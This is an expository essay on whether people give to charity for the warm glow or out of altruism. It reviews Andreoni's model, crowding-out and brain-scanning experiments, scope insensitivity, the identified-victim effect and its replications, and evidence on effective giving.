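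We can test this by comparing how reward estimates and considered judgements can be mistaken. A reward estimate is wrong if the reward turns out larger or smaller than expected, as the donor's early estimates for charity A were. The judgement that B matters more isn't made wrong by an unexpected reward. If giving to B felt even flatter than expected, the donor would learn about their own feelings, but not about which gift was better. A slaveholder who expected to enjoy his wealth, and did enjoy it, made no prediction error, even though owning slaves was wrong.

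A defender of the content claim could say that "B matters more" refers to the valence B would have after long reflection. That is a better theory, but it resembles Lewis's definition of value and needs the same kind of philosophical defence, because brain scans could not show that this is what people mean.

Another of Byrnes's arguments may support the content claim less than it seems to. If someone's brain gives high valence to thoughts of the moon, coolness will seem to be a property of the moon itself, when their brain has only learned to like moon-related thoughts. He suspects that the same illusion makes people believe in moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. But he also points out that people get a snap feeling of how *plausible* a factual claim is, and that they revise this feeling by thinking further thoughts, which bring their own feelings of plausibility. People don't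 conclude from this that the age of the Earth is a fact about feelings of plausibility.

Byrnes could answer that evidence from rocks eventually corrects people's feelings about the age of the Earth, while it is unclear what would correct their feelings about justice. This difference is real and raises a serious doubt about whether there is an ethical value for considered judgement to get right. But it doesn't show that a judgement about justice is a prediction of reward. Someone who thought there were no moral facts could still see that the slaveholder and his critics disagree about slavery, not about what each of them will enjoy.

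### Acting against a fixed reward function

In Sripada's more practical version of the challenge, an agent that learns from reward cannot "knowingly and competently" act against its reward function, meaning with accurate estimates and without mistakes. His agent with the cheese and the grapes illustrated this limit. A larger and more realistic world would not remove it, and adding randomness would only make the agent less predictable. Adding a second reward function for choosing the first would only make the same limit apply to the second.

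One reply compares rewards to the starting beliefs of a *Bayesian*, someone who updates their confidence in a claim as evidence comes in. Two Bayesians can start with very different beliefs and still converge on the truth, as long as neither starts out certain. Perhaps an agent with bad aims would likewise arrive at good ones after enough experience.

Sripada thinks this comparison matches up the wrong parts. A Bayesian revises degrees of belief, which correspond to the learned values that an agent revises. The reward function corresponds to the standard that makes one degree of belief better than another. A common standard is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it rains and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it stays dry. Evidence changes the forecasts but never the rule for scoring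 them. If a television station instead paid its forecaster by the number of viewers they alarmed, the forecaster would learn from years of data how to alarm more viewers, without becoming more accurate.

This reply succeeds against the analogy, but the wider argument is less informative than it appears, because Sripada measures competence by the reward function itself. If a woman gives up a career she loves to look after a sick neighbour, he can say either that she made a mistake or that her reward function assigned more value to helping the neighbour all along. Without an independent way to identify her reward function, no sacrifice could count against the theory. Haas stopped short of the stronger version of her own view because of this problem with testability.

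One of Sripada's examples also counts against the content claim. He imagines an agent that considers the principle "deceive others if it advances your own selfish interests", asks whether it could rationally will this as a universal law, and finds that it couldn't. Even an agent rewarded for serving its own interests can reach this conclusion, but it won't be motivated by it. So in Sripada's own framework, an agent can work out what morality requires while its rewards favour the opposite.

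### Trying to value better

Suppose the donor is ashamed of caring so much about photographs and wants to care more about the people the health fund helps. Even if humans have the architecture Sripada describes, the donor can change more than the word "fixed" suggests.

Sripada uses "fixed reward function" to mean a fixed basis for forming attachments. His example is a fan of the Detroit Lions, an American football team. Nobody is born finding Lions victories rewarding, but people may be born ready to find athletic skill and the company of their father and friends rewarding, and through these the team itself becomes rewarding. The donor might form a similar attachment to the fund by visiting a clinic it supports or by joining a group of friends who give to it. These steps would work only if they connected with something the donor already finds rewarding, so they would fail for someone with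 no compassion and no interest in anyone's good opinion.

Thinking about the gift differently may also help, but Byrnes gives a reason to be careful. If a person keeps switching between "the gym keeps my New Year's resolution" and "the gym is loud and cold", each thought may take on some of the other's valence, so that the noise bothers them less but the resolution also loses some of its appeal. In the same way, a donor who keeps pairing the dull receipt with the thought of the people helped might come to like the receipt more, or might find the thought of those people a little less appealing.

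The donor's wish to improve would depend on the donor's present motives. Byrnes accepts that all moral deliberation depends on present motives in this way, but doesn't think this makes it pointless. Someone who concluded that there was no true morality would still have to choose between sitting down and seeking justice, and that conclusion would be no reason to sit down.

He worries more that reflection may have no fixed endpoint. A person who comes to like a way of thinking changes the rules for their later moral reflection, whereas in mathematics a set of axioms settles what someone who accepts them can prove. If the donor decides early to trust gut feelings more, those feelings will influence every later decision, including whether it was wise to trust them. People also differ in how strongly they feel compassion or the need for admiration, so two careful people could each reach a stable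 view and still end up with different values.

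## What the pleasure of giving shows about motives

A donor who is ashamed of caring so much about photographs may also doubt their motives for giving to the health fund. They feel a little satisfaction when the receipt arrives, and perhaps they really give to get that feeling.

Economists also suspect that many donors seem to want more than the good that charities do. If donors wanted only for poor people to be better off, they would be happy to let somebody else pay. In a large country, the few people who care most would then do nearly all the giving. Yet *Neuroeconomics of Charitable Giving and Philanthropy* (Mayr, Harbaugh and Tankersley, 2009) cites an estimate that 89% of American households gave something in 2003.

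### Andreoni's model

Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, suggested that people also get something out of giving itself, such as relief from guilt or social pressure, or a *warm glow*, the private satisfaction of having given. He wrote a donor's utility as

U(x, G, g)

Here *x* is what the donor spends on themselves, *G* is the total that everyone gives to the cause, and *g* is the donor's own gift. Since *g* is part of *G*, a gift can raise utility both directly and by increasing the total. A *pure altruist* cares only about *x* and *G*, a pure warm-glow donor only about *x* and *g*, and an *impure altruist* about all three.

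Economists try to tell these donors apart by observing how their giving changes when a government taxes them and spends the money on the same cause. Suppose a village clinic's only donor has an income of 1,000 and gives it 100. The government then taxes the donor 30 and passes the money to the clinic.

A pure altruist had chosen to keep 900 and give the clinic 100. After the tax of 30, they can keep the same split by giving 70, since 970 − 70 = 900 and 70 + 30 = 100. The tax gives them no new options, so they have no reason to choose differently. Their gift falls by one unit for every unit of tax, which is complete *crowding out*. A donor moved only by warm glow, who gives a tenth of after-tax income, ignores the clinic's total. This donor gives 97, and the clinic ends up with 127.

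Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, use a more specific formula that also covers mixed motives:

U = (1 − α − β) ln *x* + α ln *G* + β ln *g*

The weight α (alpha) reflects how much the donor cares about the total, and β (beta) how much they care about their own gift. If α and β add up to 0.1, a sole donor with an income of 1,000 gives 100 before the tax, whatever the mixture. After the tax, the mixture matters:

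| Donor | α | β | Gift after tax | Clinic's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure altruist | 0.1 | 0 | 70 | 100 |
| Impure altruist | 0.05 | 0.05 | 85.51 | 115.51 |
| Warm glow only | 0 | 0.1 | 97 | 127 |

The labels "pure altruist" and "warm-glow" donor can mislead. Someone who helps to pay for a bridge because they want to drive over it is a pure altruist in this model, since they care whether the bridge gets built and not who pays. Mayr and colleagues also use a bridge to make much the same point, and add that a gift for it would seem selfish in the ordinary sense. A warm-glow donor, meanwhile, may feel no glow. They may give because they believe that everyone ought to give away a tenth of their income, a principle they would defend to anyone. The crowding-out test would put this considered judgement in the same class as enjoying being thanked. The test separates people who care about the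 total from people who care about their own part in it, but both groups can include selfish and unselfish people.

### Books for children after a fire

A pure altruist would cut their own giving by 100% of what others contribute, but donors outside the laboratory usually cut theirs by much less. Ferguson and Flynn (2016), in *Moral relativism as a disconnect between behavioural and experienced warm glow*, list crowding-out estimates of 13% for donations to American public radio and 13% for the effect of government money on donations to international development charities. One study found 76%, but attributed all of it to charities fundraising less after they received a grant, so those donors may have given less only because they weren't asked.

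To avoid this problem, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues paired each of 85 students at the University of Pittsburgh with a different child whose home had suffered a serious fire. The student could give money for books, which the Red Cross would hand to the child, and a foundation added a fixed amount. Nobody else was buying these children books. Each student made six decisions with different sums, and the experimenters carried out one of them, chosen at random.

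In one decision, the foundation gave $4 and the student had $46. In another, the foundation gave $10 and the student had $40, as if it had taxed the student $6 to pay for the child's books. On average, students gave 97 cents less for every dollar shifted this way, which is too close to a full dollar to rule out pure altruism. When the foundation's contribution rose from $28 to $34, they gave only 82 cents less per dollar shifted.

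Andreoni's model can explain the difference. If a child has hardly any books, another one matters a lot to a donor who cares about the child. As the child gets more books, each extra one matters less, but the student's gift is still just as much the student's own. An impure altruist's reasons for giving an extra dollar therefore shift towards warm glow. The evidence for the fall is only moderately strong, since a drop this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The fall was clearer in a related comparison, where the foundation gave more and the student's own money stayed the same (about 1% by chance).

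Earlier experiments had mostly measured crowding out at a single level, which isn't enough to identify the mixture of motives. For example, a pure warm-glow donor who gives away four-fifths of their income would cut their gift by 80 cents for each dollar of tax, but so would many impure altruists with different mixtures of motives.

With measurements at two levels, Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues could estimate the weights. For the group as a whole, α was 0.594 and β only 0.021. They also fitted the formula to each student separately, and classed 37 as pure altruists, 33 as impure altruists and 8 as warm-glow donors. The other seven had mostly given everything or nothing, so the formula couldn't be fitted to their choices. Overall, the students seem to have cared much more about what the child received than about their own part in giving it, though the researchers warn that other donors, such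 as alumni giving to their old university, might be quite different.

The same estimates imply that if a student had $40 to spend and other people had already given more than $61.71, warm glow would be the only remaining reason to give another dollar. A donor can therefore care mainly about the people a cause helps and still make a particular gift for the sake of giving when the cause is well funded. Someone who sends £20 to a famous disaster appeal may be doing this, but that wouldn't show that the victims don't matter to them.

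### Giving less and feeling better

Andreoni's formula does not require giving to feel good. Ferguson and Flynn therefore distinguish *behavioural* warm glow, which is giving for the sake of the act, from *experienced* warm glow, which is the good feeling, and they measured the two separately.

Each participant earned £2 and chose a charity, for which the experimenters set aside another £2. For every penny the participant gave, the experimenters took back a penny of their own contribution, so the charity received £2 however much the participant gave. A pure altruist would have had no reason to give. Yet 54% of participants gave something, and the average gift was 54p.

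Other participants had the same choice, but could also take some or all of the charity's £2 for themselves. Only one person, 3% of the group, did so, but the option still reduced giving. Just 27% of the group gave anything, and the average fell to 24p. Yet the group reported feeling better afterwards than the people who could not take.

Within each group, the people who gave more felt better. Ferguson and Flynn think the feeling doesn't depend only on the size of the gift, because people judge their conduct against what else they could have done. When people can take a charity's money, leaving it alone already feels decent, and donating seems less necessary. Participants who could take also kept about 30p more on average, which might have cheered them up a little. But within each group, those who kept more felt worse, so the extra money probably doesn't explain much.

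Ferguson and Flynn suggest that people gave *in order to* feel moral, and gave less when they could get that feeling for less money. The results fit this explanation, but they also fit the idea that people wanted to behave decently and felt good once they thought they had. Either way, the feeling was a poor guide to how much good people did, since the charity received £2 from everyone except the one person who took money.

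### Reward in the scanner

People's own accounts of why they give tend to be flattering, and Mayr and colleagues hope brain scans can do better, because brain activity is hard to fake. *Human fronto-mesolimbic networks guide decisions about charitable donation* (Moll, Krueger and colleagues, 2006) reports an early experiment in which people were scanned while deciding whether to donate to charities or oppose them. The ventral striatum, a region that responds to money and food, became more active both when participants received money and when they gave it away. During costly donations, its activity also rose with the amount given.

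According to the review *The Role of Self-Blaming Moral Emotions in Major Depression*, however, septal and subgenual regions were active when people decided to donate but not when they merely received money. Moll and colleagues connect parts of this area with social attachment. So if activity in the striatum is evidence that donors enjoy giving as they enjoy money, activity in these other regions is some evidence that they feel attached to the people they help.

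In *Neural Responses to Taxation and Voluntary Giving Reveal Motives for Charitable Donations*, Harbaugh, Mayr and Burghart (2007) separated the response to giving from the response to seeing a charity receive money. They gave 19 women $100 each and scanned them while a screen showed possible transfers to a local food bank. The women could accept or reject half of the transfers. The rest were mandatory, like a tax, and the women could only press a button to acknowledge them. The experimenters carried out one transfer of each kind and never learned what any particular woman had chosen.

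In a study by Harbaugh and colleagues, activity in the ventral striatum rose when women received money and when a food bank did, even if the transfers were mandatory. Warm glow from one's own generosity can't explain the response to mandatory transfers, because the women hadn't chosen to give. Ten of the women responded more strongly to the food bank's gains than to their own, and they accepted 58% of the voluntary transfers that would cost them money, compared with 31% for the other nine. The researchers take these results as evidence of pure altruism in the economists' sense.

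They also found signs of warm glow. The women rated voluntary transfers about 10% more satisfying than mandatory ones, and parts of the striatum were more active during voluntary transfers, even after the researchers allowed for the money that women kept by refusing. But people may like having a choice whatever they choose, and these women refused 55% of the voluntary transfers that would have cost them something. If the extra activity came from generosity, one might expect it to increase with the size of the gift. Mayr and colleagues, two of whom had run the experiment, acknowledge that they could not establish this, perhaps because there were so few participants.

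None of these results reveals a motive by itself. Neuroscientists use the term *reverse inference* for inferring a state of mind from activity in a brain region, which is only as reliable as the region is selective for that state. Suppose the striatum becomes active in 80% of cases where people expect pleasure and in 40% of cases where they don't. If we start out 50% confident that someone expects pleasure, seeing the activity should raise our confidence only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), or 67%. Activity there can also accompany surprise, excitement or desire for something that gives no pleasure.

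The choice of comparison also matters. *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes*, a later study, reports that reward and decision regions were more active during a donation task than at rest. But people at rest are also not reading or making decisions, so the extra activity need not come from the pleasure of giving.

### From "rewarding" to "for the reward"

Even a perfect pleasure detector would leave a gap in a popular argument:

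1. Giving to charity is rewarding.
2. If something people do is rewarding, they do it for the reward.
3. Therefore people give to charity for the reward.

Bianchi, Cova and Tieffenbach (2023), in *Is the warm glow actually warm?*, point out that the idea of warm glow combines two claims, that people enjoy giving and that they give because they expect to enjoy it. The brain studies and surveys support the first claim fairly well. To get from the first to the second, the argument assumes that if people enjoy doing something, they do it for the enjoyment, and that assumption is false. A mother whose child recovers from a dangerous illness is overjoyed, but she didn't sit up with the child for three nights to get that joy.

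The English clergyman Joseph Butler explained this mistake in his *Fifteen Sermons* of 1726. A hungry person enjoys eating bread but wouldn't enjoy swallowing a stone, because hunger is a desire for food. Butler thought that getting something generally pleases us because we already wanted it. The mother is overjoyed because she wanted her child to live. Similarly, a woman in the scanner who is pleased that the food bank has received money probably wants hungry people to eat. Her pleasure is some evidence that she cares about them, not that she is selfish.

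Butler shows that the pleasure of giving doesn't prove psychological egoism, the view that people ultimately want only their own good, but he doesn't rule egoism out. The philosopher Elliott Sober objected that even if the desire for bread comes before the pleasure of eating it, someone might want bread only because they want pleasure and know that bread provides it. Similarly, a donor might want a child to get well only because good news about the child feels nice.

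What people feel pleased about when they give is a better clue to their motives than the fact that they feel pleased. Bianchi and colleagues asked 261 Americans to remember donating to a stranger. Participants rated how pleasant they had felt, along with 39 emotions, a range of bodily reactions, and many thoughts about themselves and the gift. In a second study, people could donate before describing their feelings. Participants described the pleasure as warm. It was associated with thinking well of their own moral character, believing that the gift had helped, and feeling communion with other people.

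Tieffenbach and her co-authors contrasted an agent-centred explanation, in which donors enjoy seeing themselves as good, with an outcome-centred one, in which they enjoy having helped. Their results support both. If a donor's pleasure depends on believing that the gift helped, the donor must to some extent want it to help. Pride in one's own character is harder to interpret. A vain person may want only to admire themselves, but it is difficult to admire oneself for generosity without thinking that generosity is good. Even this pride may therefore rest on a considered judgement about what matters. Still, we can't tell from ratings made after a gift which of these thoughts led people to give.

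Some evidence suggests that people give for what they get out of it. Ferguson and Flynn describe a study of blood donation in which people who thought donating benefited the donor were more likely to give blood, while believing that it benefited society made no difference. But nearly everyone may agree that society needs blood, in which case that belief could hardly distinguish donors from non-donors. People who have given blood a few times may also have discovered that they like the feeling, so donating could explain their belief that it benefits the donor.

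Other donors match what they give closely to what the other person needs. *Endogenous opioid receptor system mediates costly altruism in the human brain* describes an experiment in which 30 people saw videos of someone receiving electric shocks and could pay to make the shocks weaker. The stronger the shock they had seen, the more they paid. People who cared only about having made a gift would have had no reason to vary the amount this way. But the participants could have been paying to reduce their own distress at watching, and we can't tell from the amounts alone whether they were.

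### Carruthers on hedonism and altruism

We can test whether someone wants the good feeling or the good result by imagining a case that separates them. Suppose a donor to a health fund must choose between two outcomes and will forget having chosen. In the first, the fund treats a thousand children, but the donor hears that the money was stolen and feels terrible. In the second, the money is stolen, but the donor hears that the children are well and feels wonderful. A donor who wanted only the good feeling would choose the theft. Many people would choose the treatment, or at least sincerely think that they should.

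A *motivational hedonist*, who holds that people always act to get pleasure or avoid displeasure, can reply that the donor finds the thought of the theft horrible now and the thought of the children's recovery pleasant now. These present feelings could determine the donor's choice even if the donor knows that the later feelings will be the reverse.

In *Human Motives* (2024), Carruthers develops this answer into the best version of hedonism he can construct. On this version, people decide by imagining their options and comparing how pleasant or unpleasant each thought is. They don't need to believe that an option will bring them pleasure later. The theory therefore avoids many of the standard counterexamples, such as the person who leaves everything to charity in a will and won't be alive to enjoy it. It also fits the evidence that generous choices use the same valuation system as selfish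 ones.

Carruthers nevertheless rejects hedonism because he is an evaluativist about pleasure, which means he thinks pleasure represents its object as good, much as a visual experience represents a tomato as red. Someone who picks the ripest tomato relies on a visual experience, but they are choosing a tomato, not an experience. Likewise, when the thought of a child's recovery pleases the donor, the recovery is what seems good, and the donor gives for its sake. If pleasure were instead an intrinsically good quality of experience, and people chose whichever option came with more of it, hedonism would be true and the donor would ultimately be responding to their own feelings. Carruthers concludes that people have many kinds of basic motive, including genuine altruism and a sense of duty.

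One might object that if the good that pleasure represents is adaptive value, as Carruthers argues, altruism is self-interest after all. A defender could reply that the donor isn't trying to promote survival or reproduction. Parents' love for their children evolved because it helped to spread the parents' genes, but hardly any parent loves a child with that in mind.

A more serious difficulty is that Carruthers's way of avoiding hedonism depends on a disputed theory. According to Barlassina's imperativism, pleasure is directed at itself, so a donor who acted on pleasure alone would be trying to prolong a feeling. Donors need not be acting on pleasure alone if, as Barlassina thinks, most urges to act don't come from valence, or if people can want to give without liking it. But anyone who believes both that pleasure determines every choice and that pleasure is directed only at itself will find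 it hard to avoid hedonism, and they couldn't use a scan of the striatum to decide which belief to give up.

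## When giving departs from considered judgement

Suppose the donor decides, after some thought, that this year's money should go to the health fund. That evening a letter arrives with a photograph of a child who needs school fees, and the donor pays those instead. This fits Watson's view that people often desire a thing out of proportion to the value they see in it. Many psychology experiments seem to show donors doing this, but in few of them did psychologists ask the donors what they judged best.

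Giving departs from considered judgement in this sense only when the same person judges one gift better on reflection but makes another because of how it feels. A difference between two groups can't show this, because each group may be doing what it thinks best. A donor who knowingly supports a less effective charity may also be following their considered judgement, if they think effectiveness isn't all that matters. Choices that result from ignorance or simple slips don't count, because feeling didn't sway them.

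An experimenter could ask people in a calm moment which of two gifts they ought to make, then offer both a week later, with a photograph attached to the less favoured one for a random half of the group. If the photograph shifted money to that gift, and people wanted to move it back the next day, that would be strong evidence that their giving had departed from their considered judgement. The best-known experiments each include only part of this design.

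### The price of a bird

In a survey that Desvousges and colleagues published in 1993, Americans said how much their household would pay each year, through higher prices, to cover waste-oil ponds with nets and keep migrating birds from drowning. One group read that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, a second group 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were about $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists call this *scope insensitivity*, meaning that the amount people offer hardly changes with the size of the problem.

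The answers imply that a household would pay 4 cents per bird to save 2,000 birds, 0.39 cents to save 20,000, and 0.044 cents to save 200,000, so the implied price per bird falls about ninetyfold. Daniel Kahneman's explanation was that people imagine a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and that their answer reflects how bad this image makes them feel, which depends little on the number of birds.

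Such surveys are called *contingent valuation*, and governments have used them to put a price on damage from oil spills. The economists Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman argued that the answers express approval of a good cause, or the warm glow of supporting one, and don't measure the value of the thing itself. Michael Hanemann, who defended the method, pointed out that respondents had also read what share of all the birds would die. The shares were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%", which don't sound very different. He added that in many other surveys people did offer more money for a larger benefit.

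Whoever is right about the method, the survey can't show that anyone went against their own judgement. Each person saw only one number. Someone who cares whether the bird population survives could defend offering much the same in all three cases, since none of the losses threatened it, but someone who thinks each bird matters could not. The averages don't show which view people held. The survey was also about prices, not gifts. *The puzzle and challenge*, a review chapter on ineffective giving, warns that the evidence for scope insensitivity comes largely from small experiments outside charity.

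This defence is weaker in some studies where human lives are at stake. *Pseudoinefficacy* (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga, 2015) describes an experiment in which people could send clean water that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. They were less willing to send it to a camp of 250,000 people than to a camp of 11,000. The number saved would be the same, but it was 1.8% of the larger camp and 41% of the smaller one. *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) found that when people saw an aid project by itself, the proportion rescued was its easiest feature to evaluate. People may therefore rely on the proportion because they have nothing to compare the number with, and might stop doing so if they saw both camps together.

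Västfjäll and his co-authors also asked 543 Americans to imagine feeding a starving child and to rate the warm glow they would expect, from 0 to 100. The average was 54.9 when the child appeared alone, 50.8 when a second child appeared whom they could not help, and 47.1 when there were six such children. The ratings fell in the same order when each person rated every scene. The child they could help would benefit just as much in each case, so the expected glow was a poor measure of the good done. But nobody in this experiment gave any money, and it isn't obviously a mistake to feel less cheerful when six other children will get no help.

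### One child or many

In 1987 a child known as Baby Jessica fell into a well in Texas, and the public sent more than $700,000. The *identified-victim effect* is the tendency to give more to a particular person than to people presented only as statistics. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) studied this effect in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each for an unrelated survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. People who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.17 on average, while those who saw a picture of a little girl and read a few lines about her gave $2.83.

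Other participants first read a short lesson about the effect, with Baby Jessica as the example. They gave only $1.36 to the girl and $1.26 in response to the statistics. The lesson removed most of the extra money for the girl without helping anyone else.

People who knew how a picture could affect them stopped giving extra because of it. This may not have been judgement correcting feeling, since if they had concluded that all the children mattered equally, they could just as well have given more to the children in the statistics. Small and colleagues say that there is no correct amount to give, and that the bias consists only in caring inconsistently. They also worried that participants had taken "more" to mean "too much" and had tried to please the experimenters, so they checked this with a second experiment that used different wording.

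No participant saw both appeals, so no individual was inconsistent. The evidence about feeling is mixed. Participants rated how upset, touched and sympathetic they felt and how far they thought they ought to help, and their combined ratings didn't differ reliably between the groups. But these ratings correlated more strongly with giving among people who saw the girl without the lesson (0.55) than in the other groups (0.33 to 0.39).

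Later work suggests that there was little effect to correct. Maier and colleagues tried to replicate the study and found no difference. *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists their attempt as failed, with an estimated effect of 0.000. Feldman, a psychologist who took part in the replication, summarises the wider evidence in a signed peer review. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 results found only a weak effect, a correlation of 0.05, and one of its studies, with 12,802 participants, found almost none. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same studies and corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the correlation fell to 0.002. A replication of another classic experiment on the effect, with 2,003 Americans, also found no advantage for a single identified victim.

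The identifiable victim effect may still appear in some conditions. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it’s not too sad*, found that people in a bad mood gave more to identified victims, whereas people in a good mood didn't. But *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* (2024) reports five experiments in which identifying a victim reliably strengthened feelings but didn't reliably increase donations. If feeling alone determined giving, donations should have risen too. Perhaps the participants felt moved to give more but kept to what they thought right, or perhaps the feeling was too weak to change what they gave.

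The same experiments also tested *unit asking*, in which people first say what they would give to one child and then what they would give to a group. This did raise donations, and when group sizes varied, it made people more sensitive to the number of children. So a simple question can lead donors to take numbers into account without first making them feel more.

A few experiments compare how the same person responds to different appeals. Genevsky and colleagues (2013) asked people in a scanner to donate to orphans, some shown in photographs and others only as silhouettes. Participants gave more to the orphans in the photographs. Of the brain activity that the photographs produced, only activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region central to reward, predicted the larger gifts. This is some evidence that feeling caused the difference, but people might also have thought that a child with a photograph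 was more likely to be real. The brain activity also doesn't establish what they valued, because activity in reward regions could reflect either warm glow or acting in line with deeply held moral values, according to *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism*, a 2025 review.

Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, asked 107 Swedish students to donate to one, two or eight named children, shown in photographs. Each student made all three kinds of decision and had 70 kronor to give from, and one decision, chosen at random, set the real donation. The average gift was 24.9 kronor for one child, 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight, which is about 2.7 kronor for each of the eight. The researchers also measured activity in the cheek muscle used in smiling, as a sign of pleasant feeling. This activity was strongest for the single child, where it correlated with larger gifts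 (0.44), but it hardly correlated with gifts to eight children (0.16).

This decline in feeling and giving as the number of people in need grows is called *compassion fade*. If 20 kronor buys the same amount of food whether one child eats it or eight children share it, the gift does about as much good either way, so there is no need to give more to the larger group. But the students gave the larger group less. Nobody asked them why, but it is hard to think of a reason that most of them would defend.

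A further experiment shows that feeling and judgement can be hard to separate. Students who read about eight unrelated children said they would give 20 kronor, while students who read that the same eight children were a family said 32.1, about as much as for a single child. Feelings about helping were stronger for the family, but people also judged the family's need to be greater, at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 2.9 for the unrelated children. The word "family" may have led people to give more than their judgement supported, or it may have changed their judgement.

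### Choosing a charity like a restaurant

These researchers all suspect that donors are trying to do good and that feelings get in the way. If so, donors should choose better once they have clear information and can compare their options. Experiments have confirmed this for choices within one cause, such as saving one child or eight children with the same disease. In *Impediments to effective altruism*, Berman, Barasch and colleagues (2018) looked at choices between causes and found that many people don't think a donor has to choose the charity that does the most good.

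First, 126 people rated from 1 to 7 how much various choices should depend on personal taste rather than objective measures. Charity scored 4.85, about the same as choosing a restaurant (4.74). Investments scored 3.74 and medical treatments 3.42. Only art, at 5.68, seemed clearly more personal than charity.

In one study, 404 people read about Mary, who had to choose between two charities. With $100, one charity could feed five children in Africa for a month, and the other could give one homeless person in her own community two hours of job training. Some participants read that Mary felt emotionally connected to her local community. When asked where she should donate, on a scale from 1 (the local charity) to 7 (the African one), they gave an average answer of 3.00. But when asked where she should donate to do the greatest good for the greatest number, the average was 4.55. When Mary instead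 felt connected to people in poor countries, the averages were 5.26 and 5.59, a difference too small to be reliable. So people's advice depended heavily on which group Mary felt connected to, and they could recommend the local charity while rating the African one as more effective.

An answer of 4.55 is only a little above the midpoint, so many participants must have been unsure which charity did more good, or even favoured the local one. Mary's feelings seem to have influenced that answer too. Still, the two answers differ by about a point and a half, and the difference also appeared when Berman and colleagues compared each person's own answers.

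In the Association for Psychological Science's *The “Warm Glow” of Giving May Overshadow Doing the Greatest Good*, Berman explains that people don't necessarily think they *should* decide by outcomes. An ineffective gift therefore may not go against the giver's considered judgement. Suppose three people each give £100 to a cancer charity when the same money would do more good at a malaria charity. Alice has never heard that charities differ so much in effectiveness. Ben has, but his mother died of cancer, and he thinks people may rightly support causes that have touched their lives. Carla has long thought she ought to give to the malaria charity, but she gives to the cancer charity because its appeal moves her. Only Carla has acted against her considered judgement. Ben has acted on his, so someone who thinks he is wrong has to argue with him about ethics rather than tell him to be less emotional.

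*The Many Obstacles to Effective Giving* (Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow, 2020) reports both Alices and Bens, or at least people who resembled them. Correcting misconceptions about charities led people to give more effectively, but some still preferred less effective causes they felt connected to. Members of the effective altruism movement, who try to do as much good as they can with what they give, chose effective charities in every task. Carlas are harder to identify, because Ben and Carla could both prefer the less effective cause. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to ask which gift the person thought they ought to make.

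Another of Berman's experiments bears on whether "charity is personal" is just an excuse. People chose between funding research on arthritis, heart disease or cancer, with effectiveness ratings of 92, 86 and 74. Those who imagined being president of a medical centre were more likely to choose a higher-rated option than those who imagined being private donors. Evidently, people could use the ratings when they thought it was their job to. This fits the idea that donors make excuses when nobody holds them to account, but it fits equally well with the reasonable view that someone spending an institution's money has duties that a person spending their own doesn't.

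In the other experiment, participants judged a Mr Peterson, who had funded either the most or the least effective department. Choosing the least effective one lowered the rating of his decision from 5.65 to 3.89 out of 7 when he was president, but only from 5.56 to 4.83 when he was a private donor. Participants therefore thought the donor's choice of the least effective department was somewhat worse, but still fairly good. This makes it harder to tell when giving departs from a person's judgement. Someone can judge that the health fund does more good, and even that giving to it would be more admirable, while also judging that they may pay the school fees. Paying the fees goes against their judgement only if they think the money *ought* to go to the health fund.

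Most of these choices were hypothetical, and what people say about Mary may differ from what they would say about their own gifts. Surveys of donors also can't settle the ethical question of whether donors ought to be impartial, because a popular view about charity can be wrong.

### Generous by mistake

Someone who gives to the charity they judged worse may have done so by mistake rather than because of a feeling. Hutcherson, Bushong and Rangel (2015), in *A Neurocomputational Model of Altruistic Choice and Its Implications*, modelled how this could happen and concluded that many generous choices are mistakes.

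In one brain-scanning study, 51 men each made 180 choices about money for themselves and an anonymous partner. Each time, the man could choose $50 for each of them or accept a proposal that gave one of them more than $50 and the other less. On average, the men made the generous choice, giving up money to benefit their partner, 21% of the time.

In the model, evidence for or against the proposal builds up from moment to moment:

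Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ + *a*(S − 50) + *b*(O − 50) + noise

Here E is the evidence so far, S is what the proposal offers the man, and O is what it offers the other person. The weights *a* and *b* measure how much each person's money counts in his choices. He accepts if E reaches an upper threshold first and rejects if it reaches a lower one first. Both thresholds can move closer to zero over time, so he eventually decides even when the options are nearly equal.

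The average weights were 0.006 for the man's own money and 0.001 for his partner's. Suppose a man with these weights could accept $40 for himself and $90 for his partner instead of $50 each. Each step adds 0.006 × (−10) + 0.001 × 40 = −0.02, which moves E towards rejecting. But the noise at each step has a standard deviation of 0.1, five times as large, so E will sometimes reach the accepting threshold first. He then gives up $10 even though his weights favoured keeping it, and the model counts this as an error.

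By this measure, Hutcherson and colleagues estimate that 49% of the generous choices were errors, compared with 10% of the selfish ones. The imbalance arises because most of the men gave their own money much more weight than the other person's. Their weights usually favoured the selfish option, so they had far more chances to choose generously by mistake than selfishly.

The experiment also allowed a check for regret, because after each choice there was a 40% chance that the computer would reverse it. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tends to rise with how much people value an outcome. Its response to a reversal was more positive after generous choices than after selfish ones, as if the men were relieved to get their money back. The difference was larger in men whose generous choices were more often errors according to the model. Inferring relief from brain activity is risky,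 but one would expect this pattern if some of the men had noticed their mistakes.

"Error" here means a departure from the weights that best fit the man's own choices. These weights are closer to psychological value than to considered judgement, and nobody asked the men how much they thought their partner's money should count. Suppose the man in the example believes, on reflection, that a dollar matters equally whoever gets it. By his own judgement, he was right to accept $40 and $90, since together they receive $130 instead of $100. His mistakes would be the selfish choices that lowered the total, most of which would count as correct under the model. So evidence from the model that someone's generosity was accidental does not show that they disapproved of it.

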